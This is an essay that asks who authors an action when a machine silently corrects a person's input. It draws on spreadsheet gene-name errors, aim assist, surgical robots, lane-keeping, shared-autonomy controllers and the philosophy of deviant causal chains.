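# Who authors an action when a machine silently corrects the operator's input

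## What happens between the input and the action

Many machines change a person's input before it takes effect. Phones fix spelling, cars steer back into their lane, and surgical robots filter out the tremor in a surgeon's hand. The change usually helps, but the person may never learn of it, and it sometimes produces a result they did not intend. Geneticists who keep their data in Microsoft Excel run into this regularly. When a researcher types SEPT2, the name of a human gene, Excel stores a date and displays "2-Sep" without any message. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) tested four spreadsheet programs. Excel and Google Sheets converted gene names to dates whether the user typed them, pasted them or opened a text file that contained them. LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not convert the names.

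A gene list can run to thousands of rows, and a few dates in the middle of it are easy to miss. Abeysooriya and colleagues screened genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found 11,117 with gene lists in Excel files. Excel had converted at least one gene name in 3,436 of them, or 30.9%. Resetting the column to text does not restore the names, because Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, and the user gets five-digit numbers instead. Saving the file makes the loss permanent. The committee that names human genes eventually began renaming them to avoid the problem, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1.

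The researcher typed only a gene name, and the software changed it to a date, but she prepared the file and put her name on the paper. Abeysooriya and colleagues fault the developers, whose software converted names without notice and at the time offered no way to switch the conversion off. They also fault the researchers, and they ask more of senior authors, reviewers and journal editors. This assigns blame without settling whose action it was to enter the date. Whenever a machine alters what a person does, whose action results is a separate question from who deserves the blame, the credit or the legal liability.

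The *operator* is the person whose input the machine receives and may change. The *raw input* is what the operator did at the controls, and the *executed action* is what the machine carried out after any change. A change is a *correction* if it serves what the operator was trying to do, and a *substitution* if the executed action no longer does what the operator was trying to do. Excel makes a correction when it turns an office worker's JAN1 into the first of January, and a substitution when it turns the geneticist's SEPT2 into a date. It applies the same rule in both cases. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, Excel turns an unbroken string of letters and numbers into a date if it looks like one.

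### Four systems

Aim assist exists mainly because the thumbstick on a gamepad is less precise than a mouse. Kostic, Kisic and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Assistance in Video Games*, explain the techniques through Fitts's law, which relates the time needed to reach a target to an index of difficulty, log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W its width. A target 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of 4. If the software makes it behave like a target 100 pixels wide, the difficulty drops to 3. Slowing the crosshair as it passes over an enemy has this effect, because the same push on the stick then moves the crosshair less, which makes fine adjustment easier. Target gravity instead shortens the distance. The game computes an average position for the nearby enemies and draws the crosshair towards it, but only while the player is moving the crosshair. Bullet magnetism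 leaves the crosshair where the player put it and bends the shot towards the nearest enemy within a set range. The Astronauts (2019), the studio behind the shooting game *Witchfire*, write that "if you miss just a little, the bullet still hits the target." They slow the crosshair only for gamepads, because slowing it would interfere with a mouse player's muscle memory.

In robotic surgery the surgeon typically moves a pair of handles at a console, and the robot reproduces the movement, with deliberate changes, using instruments inside the patient. Motion scaling shrinks the movement. *Robot-Assisted Lymph Node-to-Vein Anastomosis*, an account of 22 operations on very small vessels, recommends a ratio of 10-to-1 for vessels under half a millimetre and 7-to-1 for larger ones; at 10-to-1, a centimetre of hand movement becomes a millimetre at the tip. Tremor filtering is meant to remove the shaking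 of the surgeon's hand. *Microsurgery Robots* cites measurements by Riviere and Jensen that put the tremor of a surgeon holding an instrument at about 182 micrometres, while the work can require accuracy of 25. Because tremor is faster than deliberate movement, engineers place a low-pass filter, which blocks fast changes and lets slow ones through, between the handles and the instruments. Surgeons using the NeuroArm robot can adjust the cut-off to their own tremor. A virtual fixture is a boundary drawn in software, either around tissue that the instrument must stay out of or along a path it should follow. If the surgeon strays, the controller pushes back against the hand or cancels the command, as *A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes. Surgeons use virtual fixtures for drilling bone, operating on the eye and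 steering catheters, according to *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*.

A lane-keeping system detects the lane markings and, when the car drifts, turns the steering with a motor or brakes individual wheels. In the steering version, the driver's hands and the motor act on the same mechanism, so the car follows the sum of the two torques. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets requirements for emergency lane-keeping systems in new cars. These systems must work at least between 70 and 130 km/h and, on a gentle drift, keep the car from crossing a solid line by more than 30 centimetres. The driver must be able to override the system with no more than 50 newtons of force at the wheel, roughly the weight of five kilograms. At a dashed line the car need only warn, because drivers may lawfully cross it and the Commission judged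 that current technology has particular difficulty telling an intended crossing from an accidental one. Manufacturers must also document how their system recognises a manoeuvre that the driver probably intends and suppresses its correction.

As a programmer types, a code autocomplete model predicts what comes next, anything from the rest of a name to a whole function. The editor displays the prediction in grey after the cursor or in a menu beside it, and adds it to the file only if she presses a key, usually Tab. If she types something else, the suggestion disappears.

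Pressing Tab to accept an autocomplete suggestion is an acceptance step, which autocorrect normally lacks. A phone keyboard replaces a misspelt word when the writer taps the space bar, and Excel converts a gene name to a date when the user leaves the cell. Users can reject the machine's text in both kinds of software, but autocorrect's text stays unless they act, whereas autocomplete's is added only if they accept it. A programmer who accepts twenty lines of suggested code has responded to those lines specifically, while a geneticist entering a gene name has done nothing to accept the date. The programmer's consent can be weak, because people press Tab out of habit and the keypress proves only that she had a chance to read the suggestion. Aim assist, tremor filtering and lane-keeping don't give users even that chance, and they could hardly do so, since no surgeon could approve the removal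 of each twitch individually.

### Five kinds of correction

The term "assistance" covers quite different ways that machines handle raw input. The table sorts them by how they produce the executed action.

| Kind | What the machine does to the raw input | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Removes one component and passes the rest | Tremor filtering |
| Scale | Multiplies the input by a factor | Motion scaling; slowing the crosshair over an enemy |
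| Limit | Passes the input up to a boundary and blocks it beyond | A virtual fixture that nullifies a command to enter a forbidden region |
| Blend | Adds a command of its own to the input | Lane-keeping torque; target gravity |
| Replace | Discards all or part of the input and executes something else | Excel's dates; bullet magnetism |

The biggest difference in the table is between limiting and blending. A machine that filters, scales or limits needs no destination. Every movement of the instrument's tip starts in the surgeon's hand, and if the hand stays still, so does the tip. To blend or replace, the machine needs a second command aimed at a target, such as the middle of the lane, the nearest enemy or a date. Usually that target is an *inferred goal*, the machine's estimate of what the operator is trying to achieve, which can be wrong. Kostic and colleagues note that in a crowded scene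 bullet magnetism can pull the shot towards an enemy the player never meant to hit. A filter can also fail, by blocking a quick movement that the surgeon intended, but it cannot send the instrument somewhere new.

Real systems can fit more than one row of the table. Bullet magnetism replaces the direction of the shot, but the player still chooses when to fire and roughly where to aim. Virtual fixtures are harder to classify than the table suggests. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* distinguishes a safe zone, where the hand moves freely until the tool reaches the edge, from a restricted zone, which repels the tool as it approaches. The safe zone is purely a limit, but the restricted zone adds its own force while the tool is still in permitted space, which looks more like blending.

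Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, drew a coarser distinction from a survey of 55 systems in games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remotely operated robots and surgery. They describe each system along four dimensions. *AI role* covers who performs which tasks, and whether the human can hand tasks over or take them back. *Supervision* covers whether either party steps in to prevent the other's mistakes. *Influence* covers whether each party's commands respond to the other's. *Mediation*, the dimension closest to the table above, covers whether the system combines the two commands or selects one and drops the other. Micron, a handheld surgical tool that filters tremor and moves its own tip with a small actuator, counts as combining them. *Gekku Aim*, a game for children with cerebral palsy who have trouble aiming, counts as selecting one, because at the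 moment of firing the software overrides the child's aim and points straight at the closest opponent.

Cimolino and Graham classify 42 systems as combined and 13 as selected. None of the eight surgical systems is in the selected group. They attribute the machine's restraint in surgery to designers' assumption that the surgeon is less precise than the machine but far more knowledgeable and prudent, so the machine cleans up the surgeon's movement and rarely acts alone. Designers of powered wheelchairs assume nearly the reverse. In all nine mobility aids in the survey, the machine supervises the human, and some override the joystick. If the user steers towards traffic, such a chair may turn along the pavement instead. Ezeh and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, compared two designs. One averages the user's command with a path planner's, which amounts to giving the machine an *arbitration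 weight* (α) of one half. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scale for this weight, from 0 for operator only to 1 for machine only. The other design learns a model of the user and picks, from the safe and smooth commands, the one it predicts the user would find most agreeable.

The scheme shows clearly how much authority a design gives the machine, and in 23 of the 55 systems the machine corrects the human with no correction built in the other way. But it lacks, and needs, a separate dimension for whether the operator knows about the correction. Influence is the closest existing dimension, since force feedback lets the operator's hand feel what the machine is doing. However, Cimolino and Graham class Micron among the systems in which human and machine each respond to the other, and they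 observe in the same paper that its user can feel in complete control while the tool removes tremor she may not be aware of.

### Degrees of silence

At one end of that scale, nobody tells the operator that the function exists. A game that secretly helps whichever player is losing would belong here. Designers have some reason to hide such help. Kostic and colleagues describe a research system that helps the trailing player according to the gap in kills, and they argue that assistance must be subtle so that players don't find it patronising or regard it as cheating.

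More often, the maker discloses the function, but nothing signals when it acts. Tremor filtering usually works this way. Surgeons know about it and value it; *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues*, a review of 19 early clinical studies of the da Vinci surgical robot, found seven that reported motion scaling and tremor filtering among its uses. But a surgeon who knows about the filter still cannot say which of her movements it changed in the last minute. *Silent correction* covers both this situation and the secret one, because the operator isn't told of the change when it happens in either case.

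Some machines signal each intervention as they act. The European Commission requires emergency lane-keeping systems to show a visual signal immediately, for at least a second. If the intervention lasts more than ten seconds, a sound must follow. A sound must also accompany a second intervention within three minutes if the driver is not steering, which suggests that the Commission meant the signals to alert inattentive drivers as well as inform curious ones. The driver still does not get to accept the intervention before it happens, because the car is already steering when the light comes on. She can only choose whether to resist. She can refuse in advance by switching the system off, where the car allows it, but that takes at least two deliberate actions and lasts only until she next starts the car.

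The same correction can move along the scale over time. When Abeysooriya and colleagues wrote in 2021, Excel converted gene names without notifying users or letting them turn the conversion off. Microsoft now documents four automatic conversions and lets users disable each one. It has also added an optional warning that appears before Excel converts data in a .csv or text file, and the user can then open the file once without conversion. For these files, a silent change now has something close to an acceptance step. The warning does not appear when a user types a gene name directly into a cell.

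### What "who did it?" can mean

*Authorship* is the relation between a person and an action that makes the action that person's own doing. *Causal responsibility* is how far the outcome depended on what a party did. *Moral responsibility* means being a fit target of blame or praise for the outcome. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for the outcome or to suffer punishment for it. People tend to judge all four together. This works in ordinary cases, such as when someone throws a stone through a window, because all four apply to the same person.

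Suppose a driver is daydreaming on a motorway and lets her car drift towards a solid line. The lane-keeping system steers the car back and clips a motorcyclist who was passing on the other side. The collision depended on both the motor's torque and her inattention, so the system and the driver share causal responsibility. It is hard to describe the swerve as something she did, because she neither started it nor knew it was coming. Other people may reasonably blame her for daydreaming without blaming her for the swerve. A court could make her, her insurer or the manufacturer pay on grounds that don't follow from any of these judgements.

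The headings also have to be judged separately when things go well. Suppose a surgeon sews two vessels together under a microscope with a tremor filter running. The stitches are her own doing by any ordinary standard, since she chose where each one went. Yet without the filter her hand might have torn the vessel, so the good outcome depended heavily on a component she did not build and cannot feel working. The fact that the stitches are hers does not settle whether she deserves somewhat less praise than a surgeon with naturally steadier hands.

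The feeling of having done something, which psychologists call the *sense of agency*, can be mistaken, so it doesn't settle who authored an action. Cimolino and Graham describe work in which Kasahara and colleagues modified a device that uses electrical stimulation to close a person's hand in time to catch a falling ruler. If the device fires too early, people notice that the catch was not theirs. The modified version fires slightly later, so the person still feels in control but catches the ruler faster than she could alone.

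Official documents also often fail to separate these questions. According to a UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which can stabilise or manoeuvre a car continuously, such systems do not completely take over the driving task and "the responsibility remains with the driver". "Responsibility" here could mean blame, legal liability or both, and the sentence does not address who steered.

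## How a machine infers what the operator meant

Excel applies one fixed rule to whatever the geneticist types, but a robot arm that helps someone pick an object off a crowded table can't, because the right help depends on which object the person wants. Roboticists usually handle this with *shared autonomy*, which combines the operator's input and the machine's own command into one action.

The controller runs through the same steps many times a second. It reads the raw input, such as the position of a joystick. It estimates the goal from the input so far, and sometimes from other cues such as the operator's gaze. It then computes the command that would take the arm towards that goal, and combines the two commands:

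u = (1 − α)uₕ + αuᵣ

Here uₕ is the operator's command, uᵣ is the machine's, u is the executed action and α is the arbitration weight. Dragan and Srinivasa introduced the formula in 2012 in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, where they described assistance as "policy blending" and argued that earlier kinds of help were all special cases of it. For instance, a robot that completes the grasp once the hand is close enough has an α that jumps from 0 to 1 at a set distance.

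Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed that α, the machine's share of control, should rise with confidence in the inferred goal. They called assistance timid if α stays small even when confidence is high, and aggressive if α is large even when confidence is low. They left open where a system should sit between the two.

The same paper gives a way to estimate the goal. For each candidate object, the controller adds the cost of the operator's path so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing from there, then subtracts the lowest possible cost of reaching the object from the start. This excess cost measures how far out of her way the operator has gone if she wants that object. The probability that she wants it is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−excess cost). Dragan and Srinivasa found that even a very simple cost, the sum of squared velocities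 along the path, predicted goals well.

### The cup and the glass

Suppose a cup stands straight ahead of the robot's hand, at 0°, and a glass stands at 40°. The operator pushes the joystick at 15°. The controller has no earlier evidence, so each object starts with a probability of one half. The controller also needs a model of how people push. In this example, the likelihood of a push is proportional to exp(10 cos d), where d is the angle between the push and the object. This is a von Mises distribution, roughly a bell curve for directions. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) also uses this type of distribution, to represent the directions a robot might take.

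The push is 15° away from the cup and 25° away from the glass. The odds in favour of the cup are therefore exp(10 × (0.966 − 0.906)), or about 1.8 to 1, which gives the cup a probability of about 0.65. A simple controller picks the cup, sets α to 0.65 and moves the hand at 0.35 × 15° + 0.65 × 0°, or about 5° away from the cup.

The machine turns the operator's push 10° toward the cup. This reduces the error from 15° to 5° if the operator wanted the cup, but increases it from 25° to 35° if the operator wanted the glass. The input and output are the same in both cases, so no recording of them could show whether the machine helped the operator.

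The figure of 0.65 also depends heavily on the designer. The 10 in the formula reflects the designer's assumption about how accurately people push. Changing it to 2 lowers the cup's probability to 0.53, and changing it to 50 raises it to 0.95. Prior probabilities matter just as much. If the controller has a record of past meals in which the operator reached for the glass 70% of the time, the same push at 15° makes the glass the more likely goal, at 0.56, and the hand moves off at about 29°.

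The operator can push back. If she wanted the glass and pushes at 30° when she sees the hand veer towards the cup, the two pushes together raise the estimated probability that she wants the glass to about 0.64, and the hand turns to about 36°. This works only if she notices the error in time, and operators often have trouble telling the machine's contribution from their own.

### What a wrong guess costs

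In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) measured the effect of wrong guesses. Eight students controlled the robot HERB by moving their own arms in front of a tracking camera. Each trial had two objects on a table, and the researchers always assigned the farther one as the target. In some trials they told the robot the target. In others they let it predict whichever object was closer, so it kept heading for the wrong one until the student's arm movements made the intended target clear. Every student did each task with a timid and an aggressive setting.

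Trials took 30.1 seconds longer on average when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. The aggressive setting was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but on hard tasks with a correct prediction it was faster for every student. The overall figure is misleading on its own because the researchers had made the robot wrong in half the trials. They calculated that aggressive help would save time overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. The study had only eight people and one task, so the exact threshold is of little use elsewhere, but any machine that acts on guesses must have a similar break-even point.

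When the task was easy and the prediction was correct, the students split evenly between the two settings. Some accepted a slightly slower result because they felt more in control.

Operators can also change how they move so that the machine predicts their goal better. Dragan and colleagues trained four new users by showing them the robot's current prediction and its confidence. The users learned to exaggerate, swinging wide to the left when they wanted the left-hand object. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the average prediction score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. It rose more, from 0.21 to 0.42, for another four users whose simulated robot had the proportions of a human arm. A trained user's raw input is therefore partly a signal to the predictor and no longer a plain record of the movement she wanted.

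### Acting without settling on one goal

The controller in the cup-and-glass example commits to the likelier object and ignores the other. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that avoids this. According to *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the method keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the least expected remaining effort. For each action, the controller calculates the effort that would remain if the cup were the goal and if the glass were, then averages the two, weighted by the probability of each goal.

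If the cup and the glass are equally far away and the controller minimizes only the expected distance left to cover, the best direction under the 0.65 estimate is about 14°, close to the 15° at which the operator was already pushing. The controller can help by moving the hand forward, which is useful for either object, and leave the choice between them for later. The method assumes that the designer has listed all the possible goals and that the operator wants exactly one of them. If she is reaching between the two objects for a napkin that isn't on the list, the averaging doesn't help her.

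### Restoring a noisy action

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use a diffusion model that needs no list of goals. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, learn to remove random noise from examples. Here the examples are the actions of experts in each situation. The experts pursued many different goals, but the researchers deleted the goals from the training data.

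When the operator acts, the system first adds noise to her action a:

a′ = √s · a + √(1 − s) · ε

where ε is random noise and s is the proportion of signal that remains. It then runs the trained model to remove the noise. Because the model has only seen expert actions, it restores the blurred action to something an expert might have done in that position. If the noise is slight, the result stays close to what the operator did. If it is heavy, nothing of her action survives and the model produces an expert action of its own.

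A setting called γ controls how far the noising goes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all the way). Yoneda and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between fidelity to the user and conformity to expert behaviour. In one test, the simulated operator always wanted to reach the left of two corners, and without help succeeded in two attempts out of ten. With moderate γ, nearly all attempts reached the left corner. As γ approached 1, the paths became smooth and skilful, but half of them ended in the right corner.

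In a simulated moon landing with γ set to 0.4, a pilot that acted at random 30% of the time landed successfully in 68% of attempts with the machine's help, up from 21% without it. The success rate of seventeen human volunteers, who found the task extremely hard, rose from 1.8% to 32.4%. Help can also make a skilled operator perform worse. In a block-pushing task with γ set to 0.2, an expert's success rate fell from 99% to 94.7%.

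One pilot in that task did nothing, so without assistance the block never moved. With assistance, the machine's own actions put the block in the correct zone in 41% of episodes and in the wrong zone in about 53%. The system is built on the assumption that whatever the operator wants appears somewhere in the demonstrations, and it cannot represent an operator who wants the arm to stay still.

*FlashBack* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a faster generative model, so that this kind of assistance can run in real time.

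### Changing as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the operator's goal out of the calculation. It looks for the executed action closest to the raw input among those that satisfy a constraint:

minimise ‖u − uₕ‖² subject to g(x, u) ≥ 0

Here x is the current state of the machine and its surroundings, and g is a quantity the designer wants to keep from going negative, such as the clearance between the hand and an obstacle. Suppose a lit candle near the cup makes every direction below 20° unsafe. The filter turns a push at 15° into a movement at 20° and does not change a push at 30°. The operator who pushed at 15° ends up closer to the glass, but only because 20° was the nearest safe direction.

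Yoneda and colleagues describe two learned versions. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that considers the actions whose predicted value is high enough and chooses the one most similar to the user's. Schaff and Walter trained one that adds the smallest correction it can to the user's action while meeting a constraint on safe behaviour that doesn't depend on the goal. Both assistants need a numerical reward during training. They also train with a simulated user, because learning takes far more practice than a real person could provide. If the simulated user is unrealistic, the assistant may be incompatible with real people.

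A filter of this kind assumes that the operator means exactly what she does at the controls, except when her input breaks the constraint. It also assumes that she would never want to break the constraint. That second assumption is very safe when the constraint is to avoid crashing a spacecraft. It is less safe when the constraint is to stay behind a solid line on the road, because a driver might cross the line on purpose to avoid a child. The smallest permitted change can also be large. If the operator drives a wheelchair straight at a wall, the smallest change that prevents a collision may be a full stop.

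The value constraint in Reddy and colleagues' version is somewhere between a filter and a goal-based method. An action can fall below the threshold because it is dangerous or because it does the task poorly. In the second case, the assistant corrects the operator's performance by the designer's standard.

### Recent systems

Newer systems combine these methods. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Amazon for picking items out of a tote with a robot arm and a game controller. The system updates the probability that the operator wants each of six items, using the direction of the joystick and where the operator's eyes rest on the screen. It then computes the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled so that 1 means all items are equally likely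 and 0 means one is certain.

Entropy determines the operator's share of control. The controller plans ten steps ahead and minimises a cost function with two main terms. The first penalises distance from where the operator has steered and is multiplied by the entropy. The second penalises distance from each item in proportion to its probability and is multiplied by one minus the entropy. Hard limits on speed and on distance from obstacles serve as a safety filter.

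This rule is much more cautious than the one in the cup-and-glass example. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 are close to even, and their entropy is about 0.94. The machine's share would therefore be 0.06 instead of 0.65, and the operator's push at 15° would go through almost unchanged. Both rules increase α as confidence rises, but in this case the earlier rule gives most of the control to the machine, while this one leaves most of it with the operator.

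Twenty participants tried the system and two earlier designs. One earlier design pulls the arm towards all the items according to their distance. The other leaves the operator in control until the arm is near the target and then takes over, but somebody has to specify the target in advance.

| | Entropy rule | Takeover near a known target | Pull by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item (s) | 4.4 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
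| Path of the hand (m) | 0.47 | 0.84 | 2.37 |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The entropy rule outperformed a design that had been told which item the operator wanted, apparently because it could start helping earlier. It took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in an item. The machine's average share was 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the takeover design, but participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment had no condition without assistance. Genua and colleagues measured time, distance and effort, but did not count how often the arm first headed for the wrong item, which would have been the most useful figure for judging whose action resulted.

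In Zhou and colleagues' system, the person corrects the machine rather than the reverse. A pretrained model takes camera images and a written instruction and moves a robot arm on its own until the operator touches the controls. They compared three rules for dividing control from that point. *Takeover* gives the operator full control. *Blending* fixes α, the machine's share of control, at 0.5. *Cosine* sets α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the operator's and the machine's commands, so that the machine keeps control when the commands agree and yields when they conflict.

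Fourteen people tested the rules in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm. The percentages are successful attempts.

| | Robot alone | Person alone | Takeover | Blending | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 75.0 |
| Real arm | 8.3 | 34.5 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 67.2 |

On the real arm, a model that almost always failed alone roughly doubled people's success. The best result came from takeover, which never mixes the person's command with the model's. Equal blending did not improve success in simulation, probably because one of the tasks required people to push steadily against the robot's motion, and opposite commands cancel out when blended equally.

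Under the cosine rule, an operator who disagrees with the machine only slightly has little effect on its motion. If the model is heading for the cup at 0° and the operator pushes just as hard straight at the glass, at 40°, α is 0.99 and the hand moves less than half a degree away from the cup's direction. She would have to push at right angles to the robot's motion to get an equal share of control, and partly backwards to get most of it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem with partial disagreement, and note that users can send the arm back by pushing in the opposite direction. They also warn that the system can fail when the model is confidently wrong, because it doesn't estimate the operator's goal. One experienced user with quadriplegia did as well or better with assistance in every setting but still preferred to control the arm alone.

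### When the input comes from the brain

In all these systems the raw input is at least a physical movement, but Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, read the input from electrical activity at the scalp. Three of their four participants had no motor impairment. The fourth, who was paralysed from the waist down, attempted leg movements. *Data* (2025), the published dataset for the study, describes how a neural network and a Kalman filter, which smooths noisy estimates over time, turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm.

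A second system, the copilot, then helped with the task. For the arm, it used a camera to find the blocks and the crosses marking where they should go. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down the block automatically. Without the copilot, participants had to trigger each grasp by hovering over the spot. The supplement to the study gives these results for moving a single block to a target:

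| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer task, participants moved four blocks in a prescribed order. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). A different copilot, trained by trial and error, helped with the cursor task. The paralysed participant's performance was 4.3 times higher with it, according to the abstract published with *Data*.

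These are large gains for someone who otherwise could not move a block at all, but they rest on a crude inference. The arm copilot infers that the user wants a block when the arm is close to it. That was reasonable in the experiment, where neighbouring blocks stood at least 12 centimetres apart. On a crowded table, an arm passing over one object on the way to another would pick up the wrong one. An earlier version of the copilot also used the direction of movement, but it still picked up a block out of sequence in one trial, which Lee and colleagues counted as it stood.

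### Command, goal and manner

These methods all infer "intent", but the term refers to different things in different methods. It can be a motor command (the movement the operator means to make right now), a goal (the result she wants), or a manner (how she wants to get there). Dragan and colleagues already included both goal and manner when they described the robot's problem as predicting what the user is trying to do and how he would want it done.

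A machine may have to infer even the motor command. A tremor filter estimates the movement the surgeon meant to make, and the brain–computer interface reconstructs a direction from an attempted leg movement. Neither has to infer what the movement is for.

| Method | Motor command | Goal | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy blending | The raw input, as one part of the sum | One item from a list | Only if the machine learns the operator's habits |
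| Acting under uncertainty | Evidence about the goal | Probabilities over a list | Only through the cost the designer chooses |
| Noising and restoring | A starting point, partly erased | Implicit in what experts did from the same position | The experts' |
| Safety filter | The raw input, unless it breaks the constraint | None | Only as things to avoid |
| Pretrained robot model | The raw input | The written instruction | Whatever the model learned in training |
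| Brain–computer copilot for the arm | Decoded from brain signals | The block or cross within range | None |

The last column is the weakest. Dragan and Srinivasa saw their users reach the same goal in different ways. Some went straight there and others moved along one axis at a time; some went over obstacles and others around them. Operators may have good reasons for such choices that the machine has no information about. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) gives the example of someone who knows to take more care near a glass of water than near a box of tissues.

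A machine can learn an operator's habits by adjusting its cost function after each movement she makes. But strong assistance makes those movements misleading when the machine's prediction is wrong, because she is then resisting the machine instead of doing the task her own way. Weak assistance gives cleaner data but less help on hard tasks, where she needs it.

Ignoring manner can also lead the machine to the wrong goal. Suppose the operator wants the glass and takes a wide route to keep the robot's elbow away from the candle. Under the path-cost method, the excess cost of her detour counts as evidence that she doesn't want the glass. If the machine does infer the glass and pulls the hand straight towards it, it gets the goal right but removes her precaution. Whether that change counts as a correction depends on whether "what the operator was trying to do" means reaching the glass or reaching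 it by the safe route.

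## When a movement that passes through another agent is one's own

Suppose the machine moves the arm to the glass by the wide route the operator had in mind, keeps it clear of the candle and stops it where she meant it to stop. The movement would seem to be hers, since it is exactly what she intended and it happened because she intended it. But philosophers of action have argued for about fifty years over cases that meet both conditions and in which the person still doesn't seem to have acted. In several of these cases, a second agent comes between the person's intention and the movement, as a correcting machine does.

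### Caused in the right way

A woman's arm can go up because she raises it or because someone tickles her in her sleep. According to the causal theory of action, an event is an action if the agent's own mental states cause it, so only the first movement is an action. Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963, taking the mental states to be a desire and a belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either reason would justify the trip, but on Davidson's view he goes for a haircut only if his desire for one and his belief that he can get it there cause him to go. Most later versions refer to an intention instead, because a person can want clean teeth and know that a dentist would clean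 them, yet never go.

Davidson himself described the main difficulty in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he never chose to let go. Replacing the desire and belief with an intention doesn't help because, as Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the climber could lose control of his hands just after forming the intention.

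The theory must therefore add that the mental state has to cause the movement "in the right way". Davidson, who used that phrase, thought it was hopeless to try to spell it out. Keil defends him, partly by arguing that there is no line in nature between normal and deviant causal chains. Others have kept trying, and their attempts are useful here because each amounts to a test for what may stand between an intention and a movement.

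A deviant chain can go wrong before the person has done anything or afterwards. The climber's chain goes wrong before, and he performs no action at all. Philosophers call this *basic deviance*. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, and the only doubt is whether he killed intentionally. Most correcting machines resemble this second example. Pushing a joystick or turning a wheel is the operator's own action whatever the machine does next, and the doubt is about what she did by pushing or turning it. Machines that take input from the brain, or that stimulate the muscles directly, can raise the more serious doubt of whether she acted at all.

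One popular way to rule out the climber's movement as an action is a sensitivity condition, which requires the movement to depend in detail on the content of the intention, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a slightly different movement. The trembling of the climber's hands doesn't depend on his intentions in this way. Christopher Peacocke defended a condition of this kind, but he also described a counterexample to it.

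### The neurophysiologist

Pears gives an earlier version of the case in *The Appropriate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*. A gunman is about to fire, unaware that an accident has cut the nerve to his trigger finger. At that moment a flash of lightning induces a current in the nerve beyond the cut, and the finger moves just as he meant it to, so he would swear that he had moved it, although the lightning did. In a second case the link is reliable, because a physiologist watches the impulses in a patient's cut nerve and always reproduces them on the far side of the gap. Pears still denies that the movement is the patient's intentional action, though he would accept it as the patient's if a prosthetic device bridged the gap. He treats the physiologist differently because the apparatus was not regularly attached to the patient's body and needed the physiologist's own agency to work.

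In Peacocke's version, published in 1979, a neurophysiologist reads a person's intention from his brain and decides to produce exactly the motor impulses that will carry it out. The argument that the resulting movement isn't the person's own action runs as follows:

1. The person intends a movement, and his intention causes it, by way of the neurophysiologist.
2. The movement is sensitive to the intention. If he had intended something else, the neurophysiologist would have produced something else.
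3. A person must be the originator of his own actions.
4. If the chain from intention to movement runs through a second person's intentions, the second person settles whether and how the body moves, and the first is no longer the originator.
5. So the movement is not the first person's action, even though his intention caused it and it matches his intention.

Peacocke concluded that the theory needs an explicit ban: the chain must not run through the intentions of another person.

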